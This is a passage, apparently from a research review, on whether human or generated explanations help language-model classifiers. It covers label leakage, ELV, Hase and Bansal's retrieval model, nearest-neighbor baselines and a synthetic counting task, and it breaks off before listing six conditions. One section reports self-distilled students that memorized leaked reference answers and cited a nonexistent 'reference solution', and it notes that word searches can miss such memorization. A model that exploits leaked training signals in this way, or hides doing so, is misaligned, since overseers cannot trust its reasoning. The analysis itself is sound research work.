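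To test whether the wording was enough, Zhou and colleagues replaced nouns and some verb forms in the explanation that had produced the highest score. For example, "The man is smiling, not frowning" could become "The sailor is creating, not working." The new sentence is irrelevant to the example but keeps the pattern. When RoBERTa received only the altered explanation, its predicted label changed in 4.5% of e-SNLI examples and in none of the e-HANS examples. They conclude that label-specific cues are the main reason flawed explanations improve accuracy.

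The experiment shows that RoBERTa hardly needed the content of the explanations, but is weaker evidence that the model followed the cues. RoBERTa still received the premise and hypothesis, and Zhou and colleagues combined it with a second model that saw no explanations, so many predictions might have stayed the same with any text in place of the explanations. Replacing the cues instead, and keeping the nouns and verbs, would have tested more directly whether RoBERTa followed them.

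These cues can't have come from a test example's gold label, because GPT-3 was never given it, but they can still contain information about which label GPT-3 treats as correct. When GPT-3 had to explain a wrong label in e-SNLI, it used wording that matched that label 75% of the time, compared with 95% for the gold label. RoBERTa could learn to treat a mismatch between an explanation's wording and its label as a sign that the label is wrong. The accuracy gain would then be real, but it would come from which label GPT-3 treats as correct and not from the reasons it gives.

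### Answers that only a teacher sees

Recent work on reasoning models studies a related problem involving "privileged information", which is available in training but not at test time. This information is usually the answer or a worked solution to a mathematics problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a popular method called on-policy self-distillation.

1. The student, a language model, receives only the problem and writes an attempt at a solution.
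2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, also receives the reference answer or solution. At each point in the student's attempt, it computes how probable each possible next word is.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The student never receives the reference, so nothing is missing from its input at test time. But the teacher's probabilities depend on the reference, so information can still leak through them. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that a student trained this way began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in its input. In one answer, it began to recheck its calculation because this solution supposedly read "No". These citations became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

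Yang and colleagues explain this with a decomposition of the training loss. Write r for the reference, P_T for the teacher's distribution over the next word W, and P_S for the student's. KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Leaving out the text written so far, which both models see, the average loss is

E_r[ KL(P_T(· | x, r) ‖ P_S(· | x)) ] = KL(P̄_T(· | x) ‖ P_S(· | x)) + I(W; R | X),

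where P̄_T is the teacher's distribution averaged over possible references. The student can reduce the first term to zero by matching this average. The second term is the information that the reference gives the teacher about the next word, and the student can't reduce it at all. For instance, if half of the possible references lead the teacher to write "yes" and half "no", the best student gives each word a probability of 0.5 and is left with a loss of one bit. Yang and colleagues argue that individual training steps still push the student toward the particular reference the teacher saw, so it gradually memorizes which reference goes with which problem.

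*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. In its example, a correct response is a string of T bits that are all the same, and the student flips a fair coin for each bit. The student succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 for ten bits. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt in advance and predicts that bit at every position, so its own responses would always be correct. But the student doesn't have this bit, which can't be predicted from the earlier flips. Averaged over the bit's two possible values, the teacher's prediction is a fair coin flip, which is what the student already does.

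Results are mixed. In *CEPO* (2026), two self-distillation methods scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that words such as "hint" and "secret" became more common in training, but not when the student was tested without the privileged information. A search for such words would miss a student that had memorized answers without mentioning their source.

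Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran a control that many older explanation studies lack. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with six kinds of reference for the same problems, with no reference, and with the answer to a different problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with the right answer, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. Most of the gain therefore came from the training procedure. Even without a reference, the teacher and the student differed, because the teacher ran in the model's reasoning mode and the student wrote its attempts with that mode off. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, a full reasoning record added 2 points halfway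 through training, but by the end all the students tested had fallen below the untrained model.

Seeing the answer also doesn't necessarily make a model a better teacher. In *VC-OPD* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, teachers that saw the answer or the reasoning scored above 90 on the training set but did not produce the best students. Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest information to show a teacher. They cite a comparison using a separate, stronger teacher, in which students scored 59.5 on an exam benchmark when the teacher saw the answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw hints that described the steps without carrying them out. Seeing the answer may do harm because the teacher then has no need to consider alternatives. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that more detailed references reduced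 the number of points at which a reasoning model's solution could branch, and the model needs these points to search for an answer at test time.

Some hints placed in the student's own input during training still help when they are removed at test time. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains with abstract cues written to avoid revealing the answer, and withdraws them at test. *QuestA* (2025) added part of a worked solution to the prompt during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Without any hints at test, the model averaged 63.26%, compared with 60.44% after the same training without hints and 53.14% before training. Because the solution was only partial, the model still had to finish the problem and couldn't earn the reward just by copying the hint.

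## Can explanations written for other examples be used instead?

### Why a retrieved explanation can't contain the test answer

A system can also retrieve an explanation that someone wrote for a similar training example. For the reception question, it might retrieve the explanation about a dentist's waiting room. The person who wrote that explanation had never seen the reception question, so its answer can't have influenced the wording.

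Write D for the training set, including its labels and explanations, and E′ for the explanation that the system retrieves. The system chooses E′ using only x and D, so

I(E′; Y | X, D) = 0.

The retrieved explanations E′ come from the training set, so a reader who had memorized that whole set would learn nothing from them about the new example's label. A fine-tuned model hasn't memorized all of it, so it may still benefit from having the relevant part in its input. Neither E′ nor text that a model generates from the question can leak the gold label, but E′ can contain facts that a person supplied and the model never learned.

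This guarantee holds only for test questions. During training, the closest match for an example is usually the example itself, and its explanation may contain the label.

### One list of explanations for every input

The simplest way to reuse explanations is to give the model all of them every time. Murty, Koh and Liang (2020) did this in *ExpBERT* for three relation extraction datasets: TACRED, Spouse (are two people married?) and Disease (does a chemical cause a disease?). They sampled 50 training examples for each label and wrote general statements that explain the labels, such as that the two people went on a honeymoon. Each dataset had a single list of 28 to 128 statements. They first trained BERT on natural language inference, then used it to compare each new sentence with every statement on the list. A small classifier predicted the relation from these comparisons. Because every sentence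 comes with the same list, the list can't reveal a particular sentence's label.

They measured performance by F1. Precision is the share of predicted relations that are right, recall is the share of actual relations that the model finds, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

In Murty and colleagues' experiments, adding explanations raised F1 from 52.9 to 63.5 on Spouse, from 49.7 to 52.4 on Disease and from 64.7 to 67.9 on TACRED. But they trained only a small classifier and kept BERT frozen. When Cui and Chen (2023) fine-tuned all of BERT in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, the gain disappeared. Averaged over the three datasets, BERT scored 66.7 without explanations and 66.6 with them. On Spouse, fine-tuned BERT reached 75.5 without explanations, 12 points more than frozen BERT had reached with them. Replacing every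 word of the explanations with random words made little difference to the fine-tuned models.

With frozen BERT, the evidence on random words is mixed. On Spouse, random words preserved part of the gain in both papers. On Disease, they eliminated the gain in Murty and colleagues' experiments but preserved it in Cui and Chen's. Cui and Chen conclude that explanations help mainly by giving the model extra text, and that their content matters little.

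Using a single list also takes a lot of compute, because BERT has to process each sentence once per statement. In Cui and Chen's experiments, this made fine-tuning BERT 20 to 32 times slower. Hase and Bansal estimate that the approach works for up to about a hundred explanations but not for many thousands. A larger collection requires a way to select the few explanations that fit the input.

### ELV

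Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method, called ELV, in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*. A latent variable is a quantity that is part of a model but missing from the data. ELV treats explanations as latent variables because people had explained very few of the training examples.

ELV has a generator q(e | x, y), which writes an explanation from a sentence and its label, and a classifier p(y | x, e). A third distribution, p(e | x), describes which explanations are likely given the sentence alone. Training aims to raise a lower bound on the probability of the gold label:

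log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y | x, e) ] − KL( q(e | x, y) ‖ p(e | x) ).

The first term on the right is high when the explanation makes the gold label easy to predict. The second penalizes explanations that would be unlikely if the label were unknown.

In principle, this penalty cancels any benefit from leakage. Suppose a sentence has two equally likely labels. Without an explanation, the classifier's loss is one bit. If the generator always states the label, that loss falls to zero. But p(e | x) doesn't depend on the label, so its probability is split between the two statements, and the penalty averages at least the one bit that the leak saved.

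Both models first train on the examples with human explanations. In practice, training then alternates between two steps, and the penalty doesn't constrain the classifier.

1. In the E-step, the generator learns to write explanations. If an example has a human explanation, it learns to reproduce it. Otherwise, training pushes it toward explanations that are likely under p(y | x, e) · p(e | x), which means that they suit the sentence and lead the classifier to the gold label.
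2. In the M-step, the generator stays fixed and the classifier learns to predict the label from the sentence and its explanations. These include a generated explanation and a set of retrieved ones.

The M-step rewards the classifier only for correct predictions, so the classifier can learn to take the label from a generated explanation. Zhou and colleagues recognized that this creates a mismatch, because the generator has no label to work from at test time. They therefore included retrieved explanations in training, and the classifier uses only these at test time.

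ELV retrieves explanations using Sentence-BERT, a pretrained model that represents similar sentences as similar vectors. ELV compares the new sentence with the sentences that people have explained and takes the explanations of the ten most similar ones. BERT then reads the new sentence with each explanation separately, and the classifier predicts from the average of the ten results.

The table gives F1 scores for the two relation datasets and for two sets of customer reviews, Restaurant and Laptop, where the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion of a particular item. The middle version skips the generator and trains the classifier on retrieved explanations only.

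| Dataset | Plain BERT | Retrieved explanations only | Full ELV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| TACRED | 64.7 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| Restaurant | 75.4 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Laptop | 72.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Retrieval alone accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points gained on SemEval and 0.7 of the 1.2 gained on TACRED. Zhou and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If F1 varies about as much as accuracy does, chance alone can produce a difference of about 2.1 points between two scores near 80 on SemEval's 2,715 test sentences, so the 2.4-point gain is barely large enough to be convincing.

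The gains were much larger when few labels were available. With 1,210 labeled SemEval sentences, plain BERT scored 49.3, while a version of ELV that also trains on new sentences it has labeled and explained itself scored 66.4. Ordinary self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions, reached 59.5 without explanations, so most of the improvement doesn't require them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the explanations' content matters. When they replaced 80% of the words with random ones, F1 fell to 73.2 on Restaurant and 70.9 on Laptop, below plain BERT on both. With an equal mix of original and corrupted explanations, F1 was 76.9 and 74.0. ELV evidently uses the explanations' content, at least on reviews. Zhou and colleagues didn't report this control for SemEval or TACRED. Cui and Chen later found that random words made little difference to their fine-tuned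 models on TACRED, but they didn't test SemEval.

### An example's own explanation

Hase and Bansal object that ELV lets the classifier see a training example's own explanation while predicting its label. This could leak the label during training and also creates a mismatch between training and testing, because test examples have no explanations of their own.

Human explanations can cause this problem only for the few training examples that have one, which are 2.9% of the training set in SemEval and 0.2% in TACRED. Generated explanations are a bigger concern because ELV generates them for the other training examples using the gold label.

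But this kind of leakage can't directly inflate ELV's test scores, because the classifier has only other examples' explanations at test time. It is more likely to lower them. A classifier that has learned to extract the label from an explanation will do the same with the retrieved explanations, many of which belong to examples with a different label. Sun and colleagues' T5 models similarly lost accuracy when they were trained with each question's own explanation and then tested without it.

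Hase and Bansal's own system avoids the problem by never retrieving an example's own explanation, in training or at test.

### Hase and Bansal's retrieval model

The system has two parts that train together. A retriever assigns a probability to every training explanation, and a classifier predicts the label from the input and the explanations it receives. With f for the model that turns texts into vectors,

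p(e | x) ∝ exp( f(e) · f(x) ).

This compares the new input with the explanation itself, while ELV compares it with the sentence the explanation was written for. The model f is a version of Sentence-BERT based on RoBERTa. Its vectors all have length 1, so f(e) · f(x) is a cosine similarity.

Several explanations may be useful together, so the retriever takes the C · k most probable ones and divides them, in order, into k sets of C explanations. The score of a set E is the exponential of its summed similarities. The prediction is an average over the sets, weighted by these scores:

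p(y | x) = Σ_E p(y | x, E) · p(E | x).

For each set, the RoBERTa classifier reads one text containing the input and the set's C explanations, with separators in between. It can therefore relate the explanations to each other, which ELV can't do because it reads them one at a time.

Suppose one set has two explanations with similarities of 0.8 each, and another has two with similarities of 0.6 each. Their scores are e^1.6 and e^1.2, which give weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with the closer set and 0.4 with the other, the overall probability is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.70.

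The retriever learns from the same prediction error as the classifier. The closer set did better than the average of 0.70, so training increases its weight and makes similar inputs more likely to retrieve such explanations. ELV's retriever doesn't change during training.

Training the retriever takes a lot of computation, because the vectors of all training explanations go out of date whenever the retriever changes. Hase and Bansal recomputed them several times in each pass through the data. With all 549,367 e-SNLI explanations, training took seven days on one graphics processor.

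They tested the system on e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED, using eight or sixteen explanations per prediction in most settings. They also added the label of each retrieved example to the input on the relation datasets, but not on e-SNLI, where the label is easy to infer from the explanation. The table gives test accuracy, and the last column gives the difference with its 95% confidence interval.

| Dataset | Training examples | Plain RoBERTa | With retrieved explanations | Difference in points |
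|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83% | 85.04% | +0.21 ± 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52% | 86.03% | +0.51 ± 0.98 |
| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90% | 87.55% | −0.35 ± 0.92 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21% | 75.73% | +0.52 ± 2.29 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94% | 76.91% | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24% | 84.51% | +0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51% | 86.14% | +0.63 ± 0.78 |
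| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29% | 88.59% | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

None of the nine differences is statistically significant. Adding ordinary data worked better. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 TACRED examples raised plain RoBERTa's accuracy by a statistically significant 1.28 points. The retrieval method can work, since it raised accuracy by about 37 points on an artificial task that Hase and Bansal designed so that explanations apply to several examples.

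The results don't rule out a small benefit. Seven of the nine differences are positive, and their average is about 0.3 points. The intervals are also wider than necessary, because they were calculated as if the two models had answered different test questions, when both answered the same ones. Comparing their answers question by question could detect smaller differences.

### Why the two papers disagree

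ELV's reported gains and Hase and Bansal's null results both come partly from SemEval and TACRED, but Zhou and colleagues report F1, while Hase and Bansal report accuracy. The choice of measure makes a big difference on TACRED, where only about 20% of sentences contain one of the relations. A model that always answered "no relation" would have an accuracy of almost 80% and an F1 of zero.

ELV's gain of 1.2 points of F1 on TACRED would be roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points of accuracy. If relations are as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, about 3,200 of the 15,509 test sentences have one. If a model predicts about that many relations, 1.2 points of F1 correspond to 38 more correct relations. These would raise accuracy by about 0.25 points, or by up to 0.5 if each also removes a false alarm from another sentence. Hase and Bansal measured an accuracy gain of 0.30 points on the full TACRED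 data, with an interval from −0.41 to 1.01, so their result is compatible both with no gain and with one as large as ELV's.

The SemEval results are harder to reconcile. Most SemEval sentences have one of the named relations, so accuracy and F1 should behave similarly. ELV gained 2.4 points on SemEval, just above 2.2, the upper limit of Hase and Bansal's interval for the full data.

The baselines also differ. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on TACRED and got an F1 of 64.7. Cui and Chen fine-tuned a model of the same size on the same dataset and averaged 66.8 over five runs, which is higher than full ELV's 65.9. The two teams may have prepared the sentences differently, but the gap between their baselines is larger than the gain that Zhou and colleagues attribute to explanations.

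Hase and Bansal used RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT that may have less to learn from explanations. Cui and Chen's results are consistent with this. When they gave the ExpBERT statements to a fine-tuned RoBERTa, its average F1 fell from 68.4 to 67.2, while BERT's stayed about the same.

Hase and Bansal also tested a version of ELV with ten retrieved explanations, a fixed retriever and averaging, but no generator. Its accuracy was 87.99% on TACRED, compared with 88.29% for plain RoBERTa, and 76.46% on SemEval, compared with 76.94%. The missing generator probably matters little, since it added only 0.5 points of F1 on each dataset in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The other two changes were that the model was RoBERTa and that an example could not use its own explanation. The second change should help at test time if it has any effect. The most likely reasons the gain didn't reappear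 are therefore the stronger model, the baseline and chance. Neither paper tests full ELV with RoBERTa, so the published results don't show which of these is responsible.

In their 2022 workshop paper, Hase and Bansal list ExpBERT and ELV as two of the only three cases they knew of where free-text explanations improved performance on a language task. They recommend using explanations as inputs. Cui and Chen's fine-tuning results from a year later weaken the case for ExpBERT.

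### Voting by neighbors

Even a clear gain from retrieval wouldn't prove that a model used the reasons in the explanations. A retrieved explanation can't leak the new example's label, but it can leak the label of the example it was written for. Similar examples often have the same label, so that label may be a good guess for the new example.

For example, two SemEval sentences have the label Entity-Origin, one containing "originates from" and the other "emerged from". The explanation for the first is that the phrase "originates from an" occurs between the two items, which are close together and in a certain order. This explanation is false of the second sentence, which doesn't contain that phrase, but a model could still predict the right label by recognizing what kind of relation the explanation describes.

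Predicting a label from the labels of similar training examples is an old method called nearest-neighbor voting. Hase and Bansal's model contains it as a special case. Suppose each set holds one explanation e_i, which belongs to a training example with the label y_i, and the classifier simply repeats that label. The prediction becomes

p(y | x) = Σ_i p(e_i | x) · 1[y_i = y],

where 1[y_i = y] is 1 if the neighbor has label y and 0 otherwise. This is a vote in which closer neighbors count for more. Training the retriever could even encourage this, because it rewards finding neighbors with the right label, whether or not their explanations apply to the new example.

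A gain from voting is real, since the system has no access to the test label and would do equally well on new data. But it would be wrong to credit the explanations, because the training set already contains the neighbors' labels, so a researcher could get the same gain without paying for explanations.

This gain can be large. *Training Data is More Valuable than You Think* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces REINA, which retrieves similar training examples with their labels but no explanations. For multiple-choice questions, REINA combines the question with each option, searches the training set for similar questions with their correct answers, and adds these to the model's input. During training, it leaves the current example out of the search to prevent leakage, as Hase and Bansal do. REINA raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, a pretrained model, from 84.0% to 88.8% on the CommonsenseQA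 validation set.

One question in that set asks what the sun could do after Brawn opened the curtains. The correct answer is "warm room", but plain DeBERTa chose "shine brightly". REINA's model chose correctly after REINA retrieved a question about the sun's effect on the residents inside, whose answer was "warm house". The retrieved text included no explanation, although the retrieved answer does convey some knowledge about the sun. A system that retrieves ECQA explanations for CommonsenseQA would therefore have to beat 88.8%, not 84.0%, to show that the explanations helped.

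The benefit of neighbors varies between datasets. On aNLI and PIQA, two other sets of commonsense questions, the same version of REINA scored 0.2 and 0.1 points below plain DeBERTa. The baseline with neighbors and labels therefore has to be measured separately for each task.

It also has to be measured for each model, because models differ in how readily they copy. *Z-ICL* (2022) reports that when a model is prompted with solved examples, without any fine-tuning, its predictions are heavily biased toward the labels of examples that closely resemble the test input. When the prompt contained the test input itself with a label, the model repeated that label in most cases.

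Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on prompts where copying from the closest example gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defined made-up word endings, such as one for "big" and one for "many", and showed three of four combinations. The model had to produce the fourth. Six models strongly preferred the answer copied from the closest example, eight strongly preferred the one that follows from the definitions, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the outcome, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. A model that tends to copy would probably be more likely to take the label from a retrieved explanation and ignore the reason.

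### Separating the explanation from its label

The most direct control retrieves the same neighbors and varies only what the model receives from them. A researcher would fine-tune and test a separate model for each of these inputs:

- the new example alone
- the new example with the neighbors' inputs and labels
- the new example with the neighbors' inputs, labels and explanations
- the new example with the neighbors' inputs and labels, but with each explanation replaced by one from a different example with the same label

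The gain from adding explanations to the neighbors' inputs and labels measures what the explanations contribute. If swapped explanations help just as much, the model isn't using the reasons given for those particular neighbors, though it may still benefit from general information about the label. The retriever has to stay fixed, because otherwise it may learn to choose different neighbors for each input, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the explanations.

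Hase and Bansal tested whether a model that receives the neighbors' labels and explanations improves when it also receives their inputs. On SemEval, validation accuracy was 75.25% without the inputs and 75.75% with them. On TACRED, it was 87.49% without them and 87.31% with them. Neither difference is significant. Every version included the explanations, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the model would do with only the neighbors' inputs and labels. This matters little for their own system, which had no clear gain to explain, but that control is needed to interpret ELV's gains.

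The ELV paper's test with corrupted explanations can't show whether the classifier needs the reasons in the explanations or only the labels they reveal. One restaurant review praises "the best cannoli I've ever had", and the explanation for its positive label is that the word "best" directly precedes the term "cannoli". Only "best" shows that the label is positive, and replacing most of the explanation's words with random ones will often remove it. F1 would then fall even if the classifier had used the explanations only to count the neighbors' labels as votes. A better test would replace each retrieved explanation with a plain statement of its neighbor's label. If F1 on the Restaurant dataset stayed near 77.8, the classifier wouldn't need the reasons.

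Near-duplicates can also exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. If a test question is a slightly reworded training question, the retrieved explanation is practically an explanation of the test question, and it may state the right answer. In their summarization experiments, Wang and colleagues ignored retrieved summaries that shared more than three seven-word sequences with the correct summary. A study of retrieved explanations could similarly report accuracy with and without test questions that closely match a training question.

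QuaRTz could provide a stricter test, because its questions come in flipped pairs with opposite answers. Suppose the question about more rain is in the training set and the question about less rain is in the test set. A retriever should match them because they are nearly identical. A model that copies the retrieved question's answer will then wrongly say that less rain makes the land wetter. But the sentence that accompanies both questions, "More rain causes damper surfaces," is just as useful for the test question. If accuracy rose on such pairs, copying the retrieved answer couldn't be the reason.

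## Under what conditions does a retrieved explanation help?

Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from retrieved explanations on human-written data. The retriever may have picked unsuitable explanations, the classifier may have failed to use them, or RoBERTa may already have learned the information they contained. To separate these possibilities, they designed an artificial task in which they could control what each explanation contains, how many examples it fits and how easy it is to retrieve.

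### The counting task

Each input is a sequence of 20 whole numbers with a label of 1 or 0. The label depends on whether one particular number appears more often than another, but the sequence doesn't show directly which two numbers to compare. In an example from Hase and Bansal, the sequence begins with 962, 1, 80, 80, 34 and 40. The other 14 numbers include seven 17s and two 27s, but no more 80s or 40s.

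The first number, 962, is the index, which links the sequence to its explanation, (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), made up of the index and two pairs of numbers. The second number in the sequence is the indicator. The label depends on 80 and 40 if the indicator is 1, and on 17 and 27 if it is 2. Here the indicator is 1, and the label is 1 because 80 appears twice in the sequence and 40 only once.

In general, write the explanation as (index, m, n, r, d) and #m for the number of times m appears. Then

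y = 1 if #m > #n, when the indicator is 1,
y = 1 if #r > #d, when the indicator is 2,

and y = 0 otherwise. The example also has more 17s than 27s, so counting the wrong pair would still give the right label. The two pairs agree in only half of the sequences, however, so a model that always counted the wrong pair would be right 50% of the time.

The explanation helps determine the label without stating it. Ten training sequences share the explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If one of them had an indicator of 1 and contained three 40s and one 80, its label would be 0. Someone who saw only the explanation would have to guess the label, as with the fact b in the coin example, so an explanation-only test should find no leak.

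Whether an explanation leaks the label depends on its format. In the workshop version of the paper, Hase and Bansal translate the example into a sentence saying that the input has label 1 because it contains more 80s than 40s, and that there is no need to count 17s or 27s. That sentence gives the result of the comparison, while the original five numbers only specify what to compare. Most human explanations are more like the sentence. The counting task therefore shows what an explanation can do without leakage, which is hard to observe in datasets such as e-SNLI.

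Hase and Bansal compare each part of the task to something in real data. The index corresponds to the topic of a question or the things a statement refers to, the indicator to what the question asks about that topic, and the explanation to text that supplies missing facts or resolves an ambiguity.

One of their invented examples asks how many hours it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The explanation is that the cities are 400 km apart by road and a car might average 50 km per hour, so the trip takes about 8 hours. The two cities could serve as the index and the request for a travel time as the indicator. The distance would still help answer a later question about how much fuel the trip requires, but the 8 hours, the answer to the original question, would not.

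### Results with and without explanations

The standard version has 5,000 training sequences, ten for each of 500 index values. Hase and Bansal treat each index value as a separate hidden task. The 50,000 test sequences are new but use the same 500 index values, so a model could do without explanations if it learned which numbers go with each index value.

Without explanations, RoBERTa mostly failed to learn this, reaching 62.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same 5,000 training sequences covered only a few hidden tasks, it did as well without explanations as with the right explanation attached to every sequence. It then had up to 2,500 examples per task, enough to work out what to count. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. A larger RoBERTa did better when there were few tasks, but worse when there were hundreds.

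Hase and Bansal then added their retrieval model. They compared a retriever trained together with the classifier, one left unchanged, and an ideal one that always returns explanations with the matching index.

| What the classifier received | Training sequences | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence only | 5,000 | 62.2% |
| Sequence only | 50,000 | 87.11% |
| Sequence and explanations from the unchanged retriever | 5,000 | about 91% |
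| Sequence and explanations from the trained retriever | 5,000 | above 98% |
| Sequence and explanations from the ideal retriever | 5,000 | above 98% |

To achieve this gain, RoBERTa must have learned to take the relevant numbers from the explanation and compare their counts. The gain can't come from leakage, because the explanations don't contain the label. It also can't come from nearest-neighbor voting, because the classifier didn't receive the neighbors' labels and nothing in the design ties an index to one label.

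Without explanations, RoBERTa scored about 11 points lower than with them, even when trained on ten times as much data. In this task, 500 distinct explanations helped more than 45,000 additional labels did. The difference in human effort would be larger than the tenfold difference in data, because ten sequences share each explanation.

A model that had memorized all 500 explanations would gain nothing from retrieving them, since the index already determines which one applies. Hase and Bansal therefore argue that a retrieved explanation acts partly as a prior. It steers the model toward a solution it could also learn from labels alone, but only with far more examples.

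### Finding an explanation that fits

When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the sequences, accuracy with the trained retriever fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, close to guessing. The example sequence would still have contained 80, 40, 17 and 27, which the retriever could in principle have used to find the explanation, but it evidently didn't learn to. For retrieval to work, the feature that links an input to its explanation must be present and easy to compute.

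The standard task also makes retrieval unusually helpful, because the other nine training sequences with index 962 have exactly the same explanation. In human-written data, an explanation for one example usually fits another only roughly. Hase and Bansal tested this case by giving every training sequence its own index and explanation and using new index values in the test set, so the retriever could never find an explanation with exactly the right numbers. They kept the task manageable by making the label always depend on the first pair.

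In one version, similar index values had similar pairs. For instance, if index 962 went with 30 and 40, index 963 might go with 30 and 41. An explanation with a nearby index then indicates roughly which numbers the classifier should look for. The other version assigned pairs to index values at random.

| How pairs relate to index values | Gain over no explanations | Gain over the unchanged retriever |
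|---|---|---|
| Similar index, similar pair | 7.6 points | 8.1 points |
| Random | 4.3 points | 3.5 points |

Hase and Bansal call the first kind of relevance smooth and conclude that it makes learning to retrieve more worthwhile. They don't say why explanations helped at all when the pairs were random. The retriever may have matched numbers that appeared often in the sequence, which it could have done in both versions.

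Even the 7.6-point gain is far smaller than the gain of about 37 points in the standard task. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the version with unique explanations also changed the baseline's task. But they suggest that much of the benefit depended on having an explanation available that fit exactly.

### Noisy and split explanations

Human explanations are often imprecise or incomplete, so Hase and Bansal also tested two damaged versions of their explanations. In the noisy version, they shifted each of the four numbers after the index by a random amount from −2 to 2. One copy of the example explanation might be (962, 81, 38, 17, 26) and another (962, 79, 41, 18, 28). Averaging enough copies would recover the true numbers. Accuracy reached about 92% with the ideal retriever and was nearly as high with the trained one, so RoBERTa could combine several unreliable explanations,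 though not perfectly.

In the split version, some sequences had the explanation (962, 80, 0, 17, 0) and others had (962, 0, 40, 0, 27). The classifier needed both halves to know which numbers to compare. It again scored above 98% with the ideal retriever, but 6 to 8 points lower with the trained one.

Hase and Bansal find no clear reason for this gap. It may arise because the trained retriever gives identical explanations identical scores. Copies of the same half then sit next to each other in the ranking and can fill a whole set, leaving the classifier without the other half. The ideal retriever gives both halves the same score, so it does not tend to separate them.

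On split explanations, the classifier was also 4.58 points more accurate when it read several in one text than when it read them separately and averaged the results, as ELV does. With the ideal retriever, the advantage of reading them together was about 9 points at 1,000 or 1,500 training sequences but disappeared by 5,000. These results favor a single text when different explanations each supply part of what the classifier needs.

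### Why both models need a head start

The retriever learns only from the classifier's errors. If the classifier ignores explanations, retrieving better ones won't reduce those errors, so the retriever can't learn. And if the retriever returns irrelevant explanations, the classifier won't learn to use them.

Hase and Bansal tested this with noisy explanations. Training failed when they trained both the classifier and the retriever from the start, but it worked when they first trained the classifier for several passes through the data and kept the retriever unchanged. The retriever also had to be reasonably good initially, because adding random noise to its parameters could quickly make it impossible to train.

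The choice of pretrained model mattered for the same reason. Training succeeded when the retriever started from Sentence-BERT. Ordinary RoBERTa, despite its pretraining, worked no better as a retriever than a network with random parameters.

### The failure with only the right numbers

An explanation could direct a model to the feature that determines the label and away from one that merely correlates with it. Hase and Bansal tested this by shortening the explanation to the pair that matters. For the example sequence, the classifier received only 80 and 40. This should make the task easier, because the classifier no longer has to use the indicator to choose between two pairs.

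Accuracy was about 75%, compared with more than 99% for the full explanation under the same conditions. Retrieval errors can't explain the difference, because the classifier always received the right pair.

Hase and Bansal think the model probably predicted 1 whenever either pair favored that label. In the half of the test sequences where the pairs agree, this rule is always right. In the other half, one pair favors 1 and the other favors 0, so the rule always predicts 1 and is right half the time:

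0.5 · 100% + 0.5 · 50% = 75%.

They inferred this rule from the score and didn't observe the model using it. The rule also doesn't fully explain the failure, because the shortened explanation omits 17 and 27. The model would have had to identify that pair without help.

The broader point is more convincing. A person who receives the numbers 80 and 40 as an explanation understands that these are the numbers to count. For RoBERTa, they are two more numbers at the end of a sequence, and it has to learn from the labels what to do with them. Hase and Bansal saw the same need when they added 5 to each number in the full explanations. RoBERTa did poorly with these at first, but it learned to interpret them with more training data.

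In another experiment, the two pairs agreed in every training sequence. Whenever there were more 80s than 40s, there were also more 17s than 27s. Both comparisons predicted the training labels perfectly, and accuracy on the unchanged test set stayed at or below about 75%, even with the full explanations. When the pairs disagreed in at least some training sequences, the full explanations still worked well. An explanation could therefore help RoBERTa choose the right comparison only if RoBERTa could learn from the training data how to interpret explanations.

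Training a model to predict explanations, instead of giving them as input, can teach it which of several equally predictive features to use. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents in simulated rooms to pick the object that differed from the others. In training, the correct object always differed in color, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. The agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features. When they were later shown objects that each stood out by a different feature, the agents chose the one that stood out by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time.

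Lampinen and colleagues found that supplying explanations as inputs was less effective than training agents to predict them. An agent can ignore an explanation in its input, but it has to represent the feature an explanation mentions in order to predict it. Their tasks and explanations were artificial, so the result doesn't show that predicting human explanations improves text classification.

### The six conditions

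From these experiments, Hase and Bansal derive six conditions for retrieved explanations to help:

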